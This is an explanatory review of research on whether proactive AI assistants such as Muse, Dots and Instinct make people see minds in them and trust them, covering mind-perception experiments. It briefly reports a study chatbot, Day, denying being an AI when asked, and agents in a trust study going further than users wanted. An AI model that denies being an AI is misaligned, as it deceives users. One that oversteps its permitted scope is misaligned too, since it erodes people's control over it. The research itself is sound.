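# How proactive AI assistants affect whether people see minds in them and trust them

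## What proactive assistants do and what people may attribute to them

A proactive assistant is an AI system that starts a conversation or an action without a request at that moment. A reactive assistant responds only when someone addresses it, as search engines do and most chatbots did until recently. Suppose Ana, a project manager, has connected a proactive assistant to her email and calendar. At 8 a.m. it sends her a message: "A colleague moved the budget meeting late last night, and it now clashes with your ten o'clock dentist's appointment. The dentist has a free slot at four. Do you want it?" Ana had not asked for anything and had not yet seen the colleague's email.

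Ana might think that the assistant noticed a problem and decided to act. She might feel looked after, or watched. She might let the assistant handle the next clash without checking, or turn its notifications off. Psychologists call it mind attribution when people treat or describe something as having mental states, whether or not it has them. The question is whether initiative, or starting something unasked, makes people more inclined to attribute a mind to an assistant and to trust it. Researchers can study this without knowing whether any AI has a mind, because the question is about how people like Ana respond.

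### Grades of initiative

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) defines proactivity as anticipatory behaviour meant to fill gaps in what a user needs, without an explicit request. Accurate prediction alone does not meet this definition. Lee's survey *Proactive Computing* (2026) classes a phone that silences itself during a meeting as context-aware, because the phone follows a preset rule about its current situation. The survey classes a system that estimates where its owner will go next as predictive. A proactive system must also decide whether, when and how to step in. The goal of building such systems is older than today's language models. Lee traces it to the computer scientist David Tennenhouse, who wanted systems that "anticipate our needs and take action on our behalf".

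The definition still covers a wide range of actions, from giving a reminder to making an unrequested purchase. These actions can differ in what triggers them, how much the assistant does, and whether the user agreed to them beforehand.

The trigger may be a schedule the user set up, such as one for a news summary every morning. It may be a company's rule, such as messaging anyone who has been silent for three days. Or it may be the system's own inference, for example when a model reads an email and rates the clash in it as worth raising. Oh and colleagues divide triggers a little differently, into ongoing user requests, outside events and the agent's own periodic review of what might be useful. Ana's message mixes these, since the colleague's email was an event that led the system to infer she would want to know.

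Different triggers can produce messages that look the same on a phone screen. The investor and blogger Siegler (2026) recounts in *Profoundly Proactive* that one new assistant pinged its users from the start to tell them what it could do. Someone who receives such a ping can't tell whether a model judged the moment to be right or an onboarding script ran. Because people can judge an assistant only by what they see, they may think it is as thoughtful when it follows a crude rule as when it makes a sophisticated inference.

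How far the assistant goes is easier for the user to observe.

| How far the assistant goes | In Ana's case | What Ana still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | It reports that the two appointments clash | Find a remedy and carry it out |
| Offer | It reports the clash and proposes the four o'clock slot | Accept, change or refuse the proposal |
| Act | It moves the appointment and tells her afterwards | Object, if she wants the old time back |

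Oh and colleagues use the steps prepare, suggest and execute. An agent that prepares gathers material without presenting it, which gives the user nothing to react to, so the scale here begins with notifying. The jump from offering to acting matters most because it changes what happens when the user does nothing. If Ana ignores an offer to move her appointment, it stays where it was, but if the assistant has already moved it, it stays moved unless she responds.

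Users consent in advance to kinds of access and action, but rarely to a particular message. In *Dots opens up*, the technology reporter Ortiz (2026) describes quickly setting up OpenAI's assistant and then, without any further input, getting notifications about things it had flagged. Ortiz had consented to the service but could hardly have consented to each observation, which is why the observations could be surprising. A reminder that the user typed in last week would not be surprising, even though it is also unprompted when it arrives.

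Ana's assistant served her goals, within permissions she gave, and perhaps acted on an instruction its maker wrote. None of this is autonomy in the sense of acting on one's own goals and without direction.

### Muse, Dots and Instinct

Microsoft's animated paperclip was offering unrequested help with letters in 1997, and Google Now was sending traffic and travel cards to phones from 2012. Three newer products can also carry out tasks for the user, which neither of these could do.

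Meta, the owner of Facebook, launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. Meta (2026) describes an agent that remembers details a user mentioned only once and makes suggestions unprompted. It can turn a recipe video the user saved on Instagram into a grocery list, or propose a menu for their dinner party. Given a goal, Muse keeps working after the user closes the app and contacts them when something changes or when it needs approval. It asks for approval before sensitive steps such as sending an email or making a purchase. Users choose which apps it connects to and whether it can only read their email or also send it. In the terms above, Muse notifies and offers on its own initiative but has less freedom to act.

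Muse gained users quickly. Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, reported from a call between Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and financial analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by 21 October. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) notes that this took a month and a half. Accounts overstate use, since people open them and then stop using the app. At the start of October, Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users*, gave the lower figures of more than 5 million downloads and 3 million weekly users. Internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* show that more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week, but more than 4 million used it in some way. So roughly a million people a week used the assistant without asking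 it for anything. It is unclear what they did instead, but they may well have been reading what Muse had sent them.

OpenAI presented its agents, called Dots, on 29 September 2026. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling, travel, budgeting and software debugging among their tasks. A Dot sits inside the ChatGPT app and runs on its own virtual computer in the cloud. The technology writer Voorhees found in *OpenAI’s Dots* that it starts with access to nothing else and asks for each further permission when a task requires it. Unasked, Dots mostly notify users and offer to do things. Siegler, who tested both Muse and Dots, says such services monitor a user's inbox, calendar and to-do list, work out what to alert the user to, and sometimes propose an action. Siegler valued, among other notifications, reminders to answer a message by a deadline stated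 in it. Dots were at first open only to subscribers on the Pro plan. Ortiz reports that on 2 December OpenAI extended them to the cheaper Plus plan and to Pro and Plus users in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, but does not give a number of users.

The third product comes from Instinct, a startup about a year old, and has had no general launch. In early October, users still needed an invitation code, according to an interview with the founder, Noah Shinn, in Huxiu's *个人Agent公司Instinct完成10亿美元C轮融资，估值100亿美元* (2026). Instinct's agent has a phone number, an email address and a cloud computer, but no app. People text it, call it or forward it their mail. In *Instinct invite*, Neely (2026), a business adviser in Sydney, describes a news brief each morning, warnings of trouble on the commute, and suggestions based on information about the user, some of which caught Neely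 off guard. Huxiu reports that the number of users is growing by 10 to 11 per cent a day, which would double it roughly every week, but gives no total. Investors valued the company at $10 billion in late September.

Such products came late and in stages partly because they need so much computing power. According to Huxiu's summary of the interview, an agent that runs around the clock needs a hundred to a thousand times the computing power of a passive one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave Ortiz a similar reason for restricting Dots at first.

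These products, however, are poor tests of what initiative does on its own, because they combine it with other features that suggest a mind. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse users can name their agent, give it an avatar and adjust how it communicates. A Dot appears as a colourful character, and Voorhees named one Puck, after Shakespeare's sprite. Instinct shows its agent in the same list of conversations as the user's friends. The makers' language also suggests a mind. When Altman introduced Dots, he compared using one to delegating work to "a high agency engineer or a chief of staff". If a Muse user says the agent seems alive, the cause could be the unprompted messages, the name, the memory, the fluent prose or the advertising. To isolate the effect of initiative, an experimenter needs two assistants that differ only in whether they speak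 or act first. Few studies have managed that, so how to interpret each one depends on what the researchers varied.

### Agency and experience

"Seems to have a mind" is too coarse a description to test. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), by the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, provides the standard refinement. The study collected 2,399 completed online surveys about thirteen characters, including a baby, a five-year-old girl, adult men and women, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and Kismet, a robot with an expressive face. Each survey covered one of eighteen capacities, such as the capacity to feel pain, and respondents compared the characters two at a time on a five-point scale.

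The researchers averaged the ratings and applied principal components analysis, a technique that finds the few underlying dimensions that best reproduce a pattern of scores. They found two. One, which they called experience, included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. The other, agency, included self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication and thought. Perceived agency is thus roughly how capable people think something is of planning, deciding and controlling itself, and perceived experience is how capable they think it is of feeling.

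Normal adults scored high on both agency and experience. Respondents credited the baby and the dog with a good deal of experience but little agency, and God with a great deal of agency but hardly any experience. Kismet scored in the middle on agency and near zero on experience. The more agency respondents saw in a character, the more they thought it deserved punishment for causing harm. The more experience they saw in it, the more they wanted to avoid hurting it. For an assistant, perceived agency could affect whether Ana blames it for losing her dentist's slot, and perceived experience could affect whether she feels uneasy about deleting it.

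The scheme has weaknesses. People rated brief descriptions without any interaction, and one robot represented all machines. Experience explained 88 per cent of the variance and agency 8 per cent, so the two dimensions are less equal than the usual square diagram suggests. Kara Weisman, Carol Dweck and Ellen Markman, in *Rethinking People's Conceptions of Mental Life* (2017), asked about capacities in a different way and found three dimensions, labelled body, heart and mind. Research on AI still usually uses the terms agency and experience, and the distinction fits the calendar case well. Ana's message appears to show remembering, planning and communicating, which are all on the agency list, but nothing in it relates to pain or joy.

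### Belief, habit and figures of speech

Suppose Ana tells a friend, "It noticed I was double-booked and it was worried I'd miss the meeting." She may sincerely believe that the assistant has something like worries. She may be speaking the way people say a car refuses to start on cold mornings, and would drop the word "worried" at once if pressed. She may also be somewhere in between, responding to the assistant socially by thanking it and softening her criticism, without holding any belief that would justify doing so.

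The classic evidence for this last pattern comes from *Computers Are Social Actors* (1994), by Clifford Nass, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber. In one experiment, students with plenty of computer experience completed a tutoring session on a computer and then evaluated the tutor's performance, either on the same computer or on a different one. Those who answered on the same computer gave kinder evaluations, as people tend to do when the person they are judging asks for the evaluation. Yet the participants rejected the idea that people should be polite to computers. Nass and his colleagues concluded that social cues such as language and turn-taking trigger social habits directly, without people needing to believe there is a mind behind the cues.

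The habit may not be permanent. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023), Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment, found no such effect, and suggested that people respond this way mainly to technology that is still new to them. Proactive assistants are new, so some of early users' responses may fade as they get used to assistants writing to them.

Telling the three apart is hard. Voorhees writes of Puck almost as of a colleague, but the same article discusses its virtual machine and OpenAI's server capacity, which makes a sincere belief in a sprite seem unlikely. Neely says that Instinct's agent feels less like an app than like "delegating to someone who actually follows through", which is plainly a comparison. Rating scales have the same problem. A person who gives an assistant five out of seven for "has intentions" may believe it has them, or may be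 choosing the closest available description of software that does things. More convincing evidence comes from people who stick to the claim when a researcher asks whether they mean it literally, or who give something up because of it.

### Trust, reliance and the links between them

Trust also differs from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that another will help one reach one's goals when one is exposed to risk. Reliance is behaviour, and Ana relies on her assistant when she acts on what it tells her or lets its actions stand. John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) sets out this distinction, which is standard in research on automation. Ana might rely on her assistant despite having little trust in it, approving a drafted email unread because she is running for a train. She might also trust it completely and still rebook the dentist herself because she likes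 the receptionist.

Oh and colleagues define trust partly as willingness to rely, and they propose inferring it from how far a user lets the agent proceed. In their example, a developer lets an agent edit test code freely but wants to review any change to the application itself. If the developer starts reviewing test edits too after a run of errors, trust has probably fallen. This is a sensible proxy for a designer who can observe only behaviour, but it can mislead because people also change their settings for convenience or because of company policy.

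The same researchers took 30 participants through scenarios in which an agent sometimes went further than the user wanted. Trust dropped sharply after a single overstep, even when the agent had done the task correctly, and did not always recover when the agent returned to good behaviour. When language models rated the agents' trustworthiness, their ratings hardly reflected the oversteps and depended mostly on how well the agent did the task, which is a reason to be wary of studies that use simulated users in place of people. The study was small, though, and it varied how far the agent went without comparing assistants that act unprompted with ones that wait for a request.

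Most experiments on this topic report effect sizes as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Other experiments report partial eta squared, the share of the variation in people's answers that one factor explains after excluding the variation explained by the other factors. Its conventional values for small, medium and large effects are 0.01, 0.06 and 0.14.

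An assistant that writes first could lead its user to see a mind in it and, as a result, to depend on it, but only if four conditions hold. First, people must read initiative as agency, although they could just as well attribute an unprompted message to a timer or a marketing department. Second, they must infer feeling from agency, which Gray, Gray and Wegner's respondents did not do for either God or the robot. Third, perceiving a mind in the assistant must make them trust it more, although a mind that can plan might equally plan against them. Fourth, that trust must lead them to rely on the assistant, so that Ana stops checking what happened to her ten o'clock appointment.

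## Why unprompted action looks like agency

Long before AI assistants, psychologists had evidence that people see purpose in things that seem to move by themselves. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short animated film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. All but one of the viewers described a human drama in which the shapes had intentions, motives and feelings, according to *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (Waytz, 2013). Heider later argued that seeing motives in the shapes, such as those of a bully chasing a couple, gives order to movements that would otherwise look like a jumble.

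The shapes also chase and block one another, so the film cannot show whether starting to move unaided is enough to create the impression. Patrice Tremoulet and Jacob Feldman used a simpler display in *Perception of Animacy from the Motion of a Single Object* (2000). Their viewers watched one small object cross a screen and change speed and direction once, with nothing nearby that could have pushed it. The object looked more alive when the changes were larger.

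Justin Barrett and Amanda Johnson (2003) came closer to the difference between a reactive and a proactive assistant. Their participants watched an electromagnet move marbles, and some of them controlled the magnet. Waytz reports that those who controlled it rarely described the marbles as having intentions, while the others did so significantly more often. The two groups differed in whether they had caused the movement they saw. Similarly, Ana causes an answer when she types a question, but she does not cause the message that arrives at 8 a.m.

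### From a missing cause to an inner one

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers a reason why people might explain behaviour this way. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguishes three ways to predict what a thing will do: from its physics, from what its maker designed it to do, or from the beliefs and desires it ought to have if it were rational. The third is the intentional stance, and it often takes the least effort. Ana doesn't know how her assistant's software works, but if she treats it as something that wants her calendar in order, she can predict that it will flag next week's clash too. She doesn't have to believe that it wants anything, because the stance is a method of prediction and can work whatever is or isn't going on inside the assistant.

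Dennett explains why the method is useful, but not when people use it. Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed an answer in *On Seeing Human* (2007) with their three-factor theory of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human mental states to things that are not human. The first factor is how readily the thing brings knowledge about humans to mind. According to *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a robot's humanlike shape, voice or gestures can do this. The second is effectance motivation, the desire to understand, predict and control what is around us. The third is the desire for company, which matters more for companion apps. An unprompted message in fluent English could engage both of the first two factors, because it reads as though a person wrote it and makes the recipient wonder why it came.

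The case that initiative is a cue to agency can be laid out in three premises and a conclusion:

1. When behaviour has a visible cause, people explain it by that cause.
2. An unprompted act has no visible cause.
3. When people want an explanation and see no cause, they supply an inner one, such as a wish or a decision.
4. So people explain an unprompted act by something inside the assistant that wished or decided.

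The premise that an unprompted act has no visible cause is doubtful as stated. People with phones get unprompted messages all day from banks, games and delivery firms, and they know roughly why. Even when the cause is hidden, people can attribute the message to something outside the assistant, such as a programmer or a sales department, rather than to something inside it. The argument therefore works best when a person has no ready mechanical or commercial explanation for the message and cares enough to want one.

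### The experiments on unpredictable gadgets

The best evidence that people infer inner causes comes from six experiments in *Making sense by making sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010). In one, the more often people said their computers malfunctioned, the more they said the computers seemed to have minds of their own. This is only a correlation, and people who are quick to see minds in machines may also remember more faults.

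In another experiment, participants judged gadgets that each came with one of two descriptions. The function was the same in both, but one description made the gadget's behaviour seem within the user's control and the other made it seem outside it. People rated the less controllable version higher on having a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions. A follow-up repeated the task in a brain scanner to check whether people were using "mind" only as a metaphor. Unpredictable gadgets produced more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is active when people think about other minds. This is weak evidence against the metaphor reading. The region is also active in other kinds of thinking, so the scans can't establish that anyone sincerely believed a gadget was conscious.

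*Object Thinking* (2012), a programming blog's walk-through of the paper, describes the robot experiments. Participants asked a robot yes-or-no questions, and it answered yes and no equally often, mostly yes, or mostly no. They then rated it from 1 to 5 on free will, intentions, consciousness, desires, beliefs and emotions. The robot that gave an even mix of answers was the hardest to predict and got the highest ratings for mind. In a further experiment, participants watched videos of a robot starting a task and guessed how it would finish. Those offered $1 for each correct guess saw more humanlike qualities in the robot than those who weren't. Both groups watched the same videos, so this result shows that wanting to predict something itself affects how humanlike it seems.

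None of these experiments varied initiative. The yes-or-no robot spoke only when someone asked it a question, yet people still saw more of a mind in it when its answers were erratic. Conversely, a news summary that arrives at eight every morning is unprompted but predictable, and on this evidence people should see very little mind in it. If initiative makes an assistant seem like an agent, it may do so mainly because unprompted messages are often unexpected.

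That would be awkward for designers, because an assistant with bad timing is harder to predict than one with good timing and might seem to have more of a mind. Waytz also describes experiments by Carey Morewedge (2009) in which people played games for money against an unknown opponent. They were more likely to conclude that the opponent was an intentional agent rather than a mindless computer when they lost or received an unfair share. Ana might similarly see more intention in an unrequested change that makes her lose the dentist's slot than in one that saves it.

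It is also odd that unpredictability would make people see agency in particular, since a stalling computer shows no sign of planning or self-control. The ratings in the gadget and robot experiments mixed intentions with emotions, so they measured a general impression of mind. In *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind*, Waytz and Young (2014) proposed that people attend to something's agency when they want to predict it, and to its experience, or capacity to feel, when they want company. They also noted that ratings of agency and experience rose and fell together in earlier studies. Anthis (2025) used descriptions of autonomous and sentient AI to test the separate question of whether acting independently makes an AI seem able to feel.

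Dennett's account suggests how the two ideas fit together. The intentional stance predicts behaviour well only when the behaviour makes sense as a way of pursuing some goal, which random behaviour doesn't. The message Ana received about the clash was unexpected, but it made sense once she had read it. Her surprise would lead her to look for an explanation, and "it noticed and decided to tell me" would be a satisfying one because the message was sensible. A timer going off isn't surprising, while a faulty computer may surprise people but doesn't behave sensibly. This reading of the evidence is plausible, but the gadget experiments did not test it.

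### Three identical messages at eight o'clock

Suppose Ana's phone shows the same text on three mornings: "You have two appointments at ten today. Do you want to move one?"

On Monday the message comes because Ana told the assistant last week to check for double bookings at eight every day. If she remembers the instruction, she knows she caused the message. She is then in the same position as the people who controlled the magnet and, if the argument is right, will see no more agency in the message than in an alarm clock. If she has forgotten the instruction, the same message could surprise her.

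Tuesday's message comes from a company rule. The maker sends it to every user who has overlapping appointments and hasn't opened the app for three days, because it wants them back. Ana can't see this marketing plan, so she may conclude that the assistant noticed a problem and chose to help. If she has had many such messages from other apps, she may guess that it's marketing.

On Wednesday, a model read a colleague's late email, found that the new meeting time overlapped with the user's dentist appointment, and rated the conflict as worth raising. In this case, the explanation "something in the assistant selected this message for me" is accurate, although selecting a message doesn't amount to autonomy.

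Ana could easily form the same impression on Tuesday and Wednesday. Her impression could differ between Monday and Tuesday, even though a fixed rule was behind both, because according to the argument from unseen causes, it depends on what she knows. The argument also implies that an explanation should weaken the impression. If the app labelled Tuesday's message "sent to all users with overlapping appointments", Ana would know what caused it.

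### Whether knowing the trigger removes the impression

Heather Gary's *Adults' Attributions of Psychological Agency, Credit, and Fairness* (2014) came close to testing that prediction with a robot. Gary showed 80 adults the same four-minute video of a humanoid robot called Robovie helping a man called Matt to design a Zen rock garden. Half had read that Robovie spoke, moved and made eye contact on its own, while an experimenter in a hidden room only looked after the recording. The other half had read that the experimenter controlled Robovie's speech, movement and eye contact. Participants then rated Robovie from 0 to 6 on seven capacities adapted from Gray, Gray and Wegner's work, such as remembering, thinking and planning.

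The average rating was 2.95 when people believed that Robovie acted by itself and 1.38 when they believed that someone was controlling it, a large difference (*d* = 1.08). The gap was biggest for making plans and working towards a goal (3.88 and 1.50). Matt scored just over 5 in both groups. In a follow-up with 240 adults, Gary varied the source of the robot's speech, movement and gaze separately, and found that speech was what mattered. That makes the finding more relevant to assistants, which mostly communicate only in words.

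So knowing the trigger greatly weakened the impression. It did not reduce the ratings to zero, although a score slightly above 1 may only reflect reluctance to pick the bottom of a scale. People also gave the hidden experimenter more credit for the design ideas when the experimenter was in control (4.05 out of 6) than when Robovie supposedly acted alone (0.88). Someone who learns that a marketing department triggered Tuesday's message might likewise attribute it to a mind at the company rather than to the assistant.

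The experiment has a weakness as a test of impressions. People who read that someone else supplies a robot's every word have good grounds to infer that the robot can't remember or plan, however it looked in the video. Their lower ratings may reflect that inference, even if they still felt they were watching an agent. The hidden cause was also a person. Learning that it was a timer might weaken the impression more, because a timer has no mind, or less, because people find a timer a poor explanation for a well-timed remark.

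### A month with a chatbot called Day

Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, studied the same question over a longer period and with a chatbot that people used themselves. They built a companion chatbot called Day and recruited 22 adults through personal contacts. The participants were aged 20 to 54, but most were in their twenties and many were students. On average, they exchanged 168 messages with Day in roughly nine sessions over about 26 days.

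Day took the initiative only within chats, which participants opened and ended when they chose. It greeted them with a question and steered the conversation. Before each session, a language model read the whole chat history and wrote a profile of the user and a set of goals for the conversation. A second model used those goals to write Day's replies. Day also followed one of two strategies. In one, it kept probing a subject even if the user tried to avoid it. In the other, it was instructed to get bored and want to learn new things, and it changed the subject often. The researchers switched strategies on fixed dates, so 18 of the 22 participants experienced both.

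Eleven of the 22 participants said that Day sometimes felt as though it had its own agenda, mostly because of how it asked questions. One felt pushed and wanted time to rest. Another was complaining about a problem when Day said it was more curious about something else, and she said this made it seem to have a mind of its own. A third tried to close a topic and was startled when Day objected that it was "invested now". Four participants liked the initiative, and one of them thought Day asked better follow-up questions than people do.

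In a final interview of about 40 minutes, participants talked through their chats, then saw extracts from other people's, and finally saw Day's profiles, memories, strategies and goals. All 22 described their earlier conversations differently afterwards. Eleven reconsidered moments when they thought Day had learned something about them. One had thought Day had worked out that they did not want to go deeper, but now realised that the topic-switching version never went deeper with anyone. Yet 16 people still credited Day with adapting to them, and participants continued to say that it "wanted depth" or had "decided to move on".

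The researchers conclude that people can treat an AI as a social partner while knowing that it is artificial. The interviews fit this conclusion, but participants who still said things like "it wanted depth" after learning how Day worked may not have believed that it wanted anything. The phrase is also the shortest way to describe a program instructed to probe. One participant dismissed the explanation by saying that nobody needs to know how a vacuum cleaner works to use it. The content of the explanation also matters. Participants learned that Day had written goals for each conversation, which confirmed the suspicion of an agenda, and one responded by calling Day the mastermind of the conversation. Learning that a timer had sent a message would weaken the impression of agency far more.

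The study can't show that initiative caused any of this. It had no version of Day that only answered, and the researchers had told the model to present itself as human, remember past chats and speak like a friend. When one participant asked how an AI could eat pizza, Day denied being an AI. A chatbot that says it is bored also gives users mental terms to describe it with. And because Day never contacted anybody between sessions, the study did not cover the kind of initiative that is new in products such as Muse and Dots. One participant hoped Day could have more say over when conversations started and ended, though she wanted more control herself during them.

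### Whether habit removes it

If people see minds in things they can't predict, familiarity should weaken that impression. In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, Epley gives the example of a car. When it starts, the driver makes no inferences and goes about the day, but when it doesn't, "then you give it a mind". By that logic, an assistant's tenth warning about a double booking should seem less like a decision than its first. Similarly, eight of the 22 Day users said that it felt fake when it kept returning to the same topics, which Yun and colleagues describe as a shift from an intentional partner to a scripted pattern.

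Habit may not remove the impression altogether, for two reasons. First, Ana may come to expect a message at eight but still be unable to guess what it will be about, so new content could go on surprising her for years. Second, describing something in human terms can make it seem more predictable. In the last of the 2010 experiments by Waytz and colleagues, participants watched films of a dog, a robot, a wheeled alarm clock and some moving shapes, and described two of them in human terms and two objectively. They felt better able to understand and predict the two they had described in human terms. So once Ana has settled on "it looks out for me", that description may make the assistant feel predictable, leaving her little reason to give the description up. Yun and colleagues say that their month-long study was too short to show how such relationships develop, and they did not measure mind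 attribution at intervals.

### Simulated users and the argument from timing

The user's character may matter more than anything the assistant does. Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* by having language models play both sides of 23,400 conversations. They varied the simulated users' characteristics and made the assistant neutral, prosocial (encouraging the user's independence) or sycophantic (putting the user's comfort first and going along with whatever the user said). They measured the share of the user's messages that treated the assistant as having a mind, for instance by asking what it thought.

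The assistant's style made almost no difference to this share. Compared with the neutral style, the sycophantic one raised it by 1.0 percentage point and the prosocial one left it unchanged. The user's characteristics had a larger effect. Describing the simulated user as anxious about close relationships added 13.4 points, and describing them as having a strong need to understand and predict things added 7.6, as the three-factor theory would suggest. Giving the assistant facts about the user from supposed earlier sessions added 3.2 points on average. Part of that increase came from simulated users asking how the assistant knew a personal detail, as Ana might well ask about a message based on her colleague's email.

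These results are weak evidence about real users. A language model told to be anxious will act anxious, so the method tends to exaggerate the effect of the user's character. Yan and colleagues cite a parallel study in which the AI's features affected people much more than simulated users, so the near-zero effect of style could be a product of the method. Results also depended on which model played the user. The share of messages that attributed a mind to the assistant ranged from 18 to 53 per cent across the four models, and the added memory had a clear effect with only two of them. Simulated users also have no daily life for a message to interrupt, and their words don't express beliefs. The user wrote first in every conversation, so the study tested the assistant's manner and memory but not the effect of unprompted messages.

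*Perceived AGI* (Cochinescu, 2026) makes the most direct claim for initiative. Cochinescu argues that chatbots seem flat because they speak only when spoken to, once per prompt, after much the same delay each time. In Cochinescu's view, two behaviours do most to separate an agent that seems to have a mind from a reactive chatbot. The first is initiative, such as speaking first or returning to an old subject. As in the argument from unseen causes, Cochinescu reasons that an unprompted act is hard to explain without assuming an internal source. The second is cadence, the timing and shape of turns, which includes varied delays, double messages, afterthoughts and silences. In human conversation, the usual gap between speakers is about a fifth of a second, and people read meaning into pauses.

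That overstates the case, since anybody who has had a reminder from a calendar app can explain why it arrived. *Perceived AGI* is also a theoretical paper, with no data from people and no comparison between an assistant that writes first and one that waits. Cochinescu cites one contrary finding, from a study of characters in a virtual world, where acting on their own motives did not make the characters more believable. Cochinescu suggests that initiative may work differently in a long private exchange of messages than in a scene one watches from outside. This may be right, but it has not been tested. Cochinescu also operates a companion app that sends unprompted messages, and so has an interest in the answer.

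The paper describes a suitable experiment in which two assistants would run on the same underlying model, but only one would write first. Half of each assistant's users would learn how the system decides when to write. Researchers would compare how much inner life people saw in each assistant. They would also record how relevant and intrusive the messages seemed, since an unprompted message changes those too. If the proactive assistant seemed to have more of a mind only to users who did not know how it worked, Cochinescu would treat the effect as dependent on concealment and abandon the design.

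## Whether acting independently makes an AI seem to feel

Ana may come to think that her assistant notices problems and decides what to do about them, but feels nothing. Gray, Gray and Wegner's respondents saw God that way, but they already had opinions about the characters they were rating. To test whether acting independently makes an assistant seem able to feel, researchers have to describe the same assistant as more independent to some people and less independent to others, then ask each group what it can feel.

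### One without the other

Something can be sentient, meaning that it can sense and have good or bad feelings, without acting autonomously on its own goals. A newborn baby can be in pain but can't make or carry out a plan. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) gives ChatGPT and the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner as examples of the reverse, autonomy without sentience. This uses "autonomous" loosely, since people set the goals of both. Its examples of AIs with both capacities are fictional ones, the android Data in *Star Trek* and the operating system Samantha in the film *Her*. A calculator has neither capacity. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues concede that an AI that feels but can't act independently is the hardest of the four combinations to imagine, and suggest a computer grown from living brain tissue as an example.

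Most people don't fully separate autonomy from sentience. In a pilot study, the same researchers asked 100 adults in the United States to rank the capacities that belong to each. For autonomy, people chose free will, independence from others, self-control, changing one's goals and making one's own choices. For sentience, they emphasised pain, pleasure and moods, but also included self-awareness, humanlike intelligence and free will. Someone who hears that an AI acts freely might therefore call it sentient partly because they think sentience includes free will.

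Earlier research was mixed on whether autonomy makes a machine seem more able to feel. Pauketat and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ruth Frischknecht, *A social cognition perspective on autonomous technology*, which linked autonomy to being seen as more competent and agentic, but less warm and less able to feel pain and pleasure. They also cite work in which people saw more sentience in things on a screen after watching them move towards a goal.

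### Two descriptions of Corion

Pauketat and colleagues ran four vignette experiments, in which people read about an AI and rated it without using one. The participants were 2,702 adults in the United States, each of whom took part in only one experiment. The AI was Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information.

In Experiment 1, 254 people read one of two sets of seven statements. One set described an autonomous Corion that "can turn themselves on at any time" and acts completely independently of others. The other described a Corion that can never turn itself on and does not act independently. Each set ended with an example in which a cool breeze lowered the temperature of a room. The autonomous Corion then turned itself on, decided to stop doing calculations and read about wind and heat instead, and kept reading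 for a long time. The other Corion stayed off until someone switched it on for a new calculation. Neither set included a statement about whether Corion had feelings.

Everyone then read the same account of Corion's working day. The morning went well, but in the afternoon the boss blamed Corion for a mistake and told it to work overtime while its colleagues stopped working.

Participants next rated Corion on sliders from 0 to 100. Six questions measured perceived autonomy (for example, how far Corion could decide its own goals), and six measured perceived sentience (for example, how far it could feel pain or perceive with its senses). Another six measured perceived mind in general, combining thinking and feeling. Participants also used scales from 1 to 7 to give their views on AI in general, including whether people should treat AIs with respect, whether fairness applies to them, whether AI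 may harm people, and whether governments should ban certain advanced forms of it.

The autonomous Corion scored 75 for perceived autonomy and the other 12, so the descriptions worked as intended. The autonomous version also scored about 30 points higher for sentience (*d* = 1.30) and about 28 points higher on the general measure of mind (*d* = 1.47). Both effects are well above the conventional threshold for a large effect. So these readers inferred feeling from independence, contrary to what Frischknecht's results would suggest.

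The choice of example may have contributed to the effect. A Corion that turns itself on when a breeze cools the room must have detected the change in temperature, and one of the six sentience questions asked about perceiving with the senses. This probably doesn't account for the whole effect. A thermostat also detects temperature, and few people would say that it suffers, but people who credited Corion with senses strongly tended to credit it with the other capacities too.

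Experiment 2 reversed the test with 256 new participants. They read that Corion had either a wide range of moods and emotions or none, with no mention of whether it was autonomous. In the example, the sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze. Participants rated this version about 37 points higher for autonomy than the one without emotions (*d* = 1.64). People therefore inferred independence from feeling somewhat more strongly than they inferred feeling from independence. Talking about its moods may increase a chatbot's apparent independence more than acting unprompted increases a calendar assistant's apparent ability to feel.

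### When the text says whether Corion can feel

In Experiments 3 and 4, every participant read about both capacities. The four groups read about a Corion that was both autonomous and sentient, only autonomous, only sentient, or neither. Experiment 3 had 741 participants and used the words "autonomy" and "sentience" as labels. Experiment 4 had 1,451 participants and dropped the labels, in case they had clashed with people's own understanding of the words.

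The table gives the effect of each description on each rating, as Cohen's *d* for the first two experiments and as partial eta squared for the last two. "None" means the researchers found no statistically significant effect.

| Rating | Autonomy, Exp. 1 (*d*) | Sentience, Exp. 2 (*d*) | Autonomy, Exps. 3 and 4 | Sentience, Exps. 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corion's autonomy | 3.20 | 1.64 | 0.73, 0.62 | 0.05, 0.04 |
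| Corion's sentience | 1.30 | 2.91 | 0.02, 0.02 | 0.74, 0.62 |
| Corion's mind in general | 1.47 | 2.14 | 0.14, 0.11 | 0.61, 0.49 |
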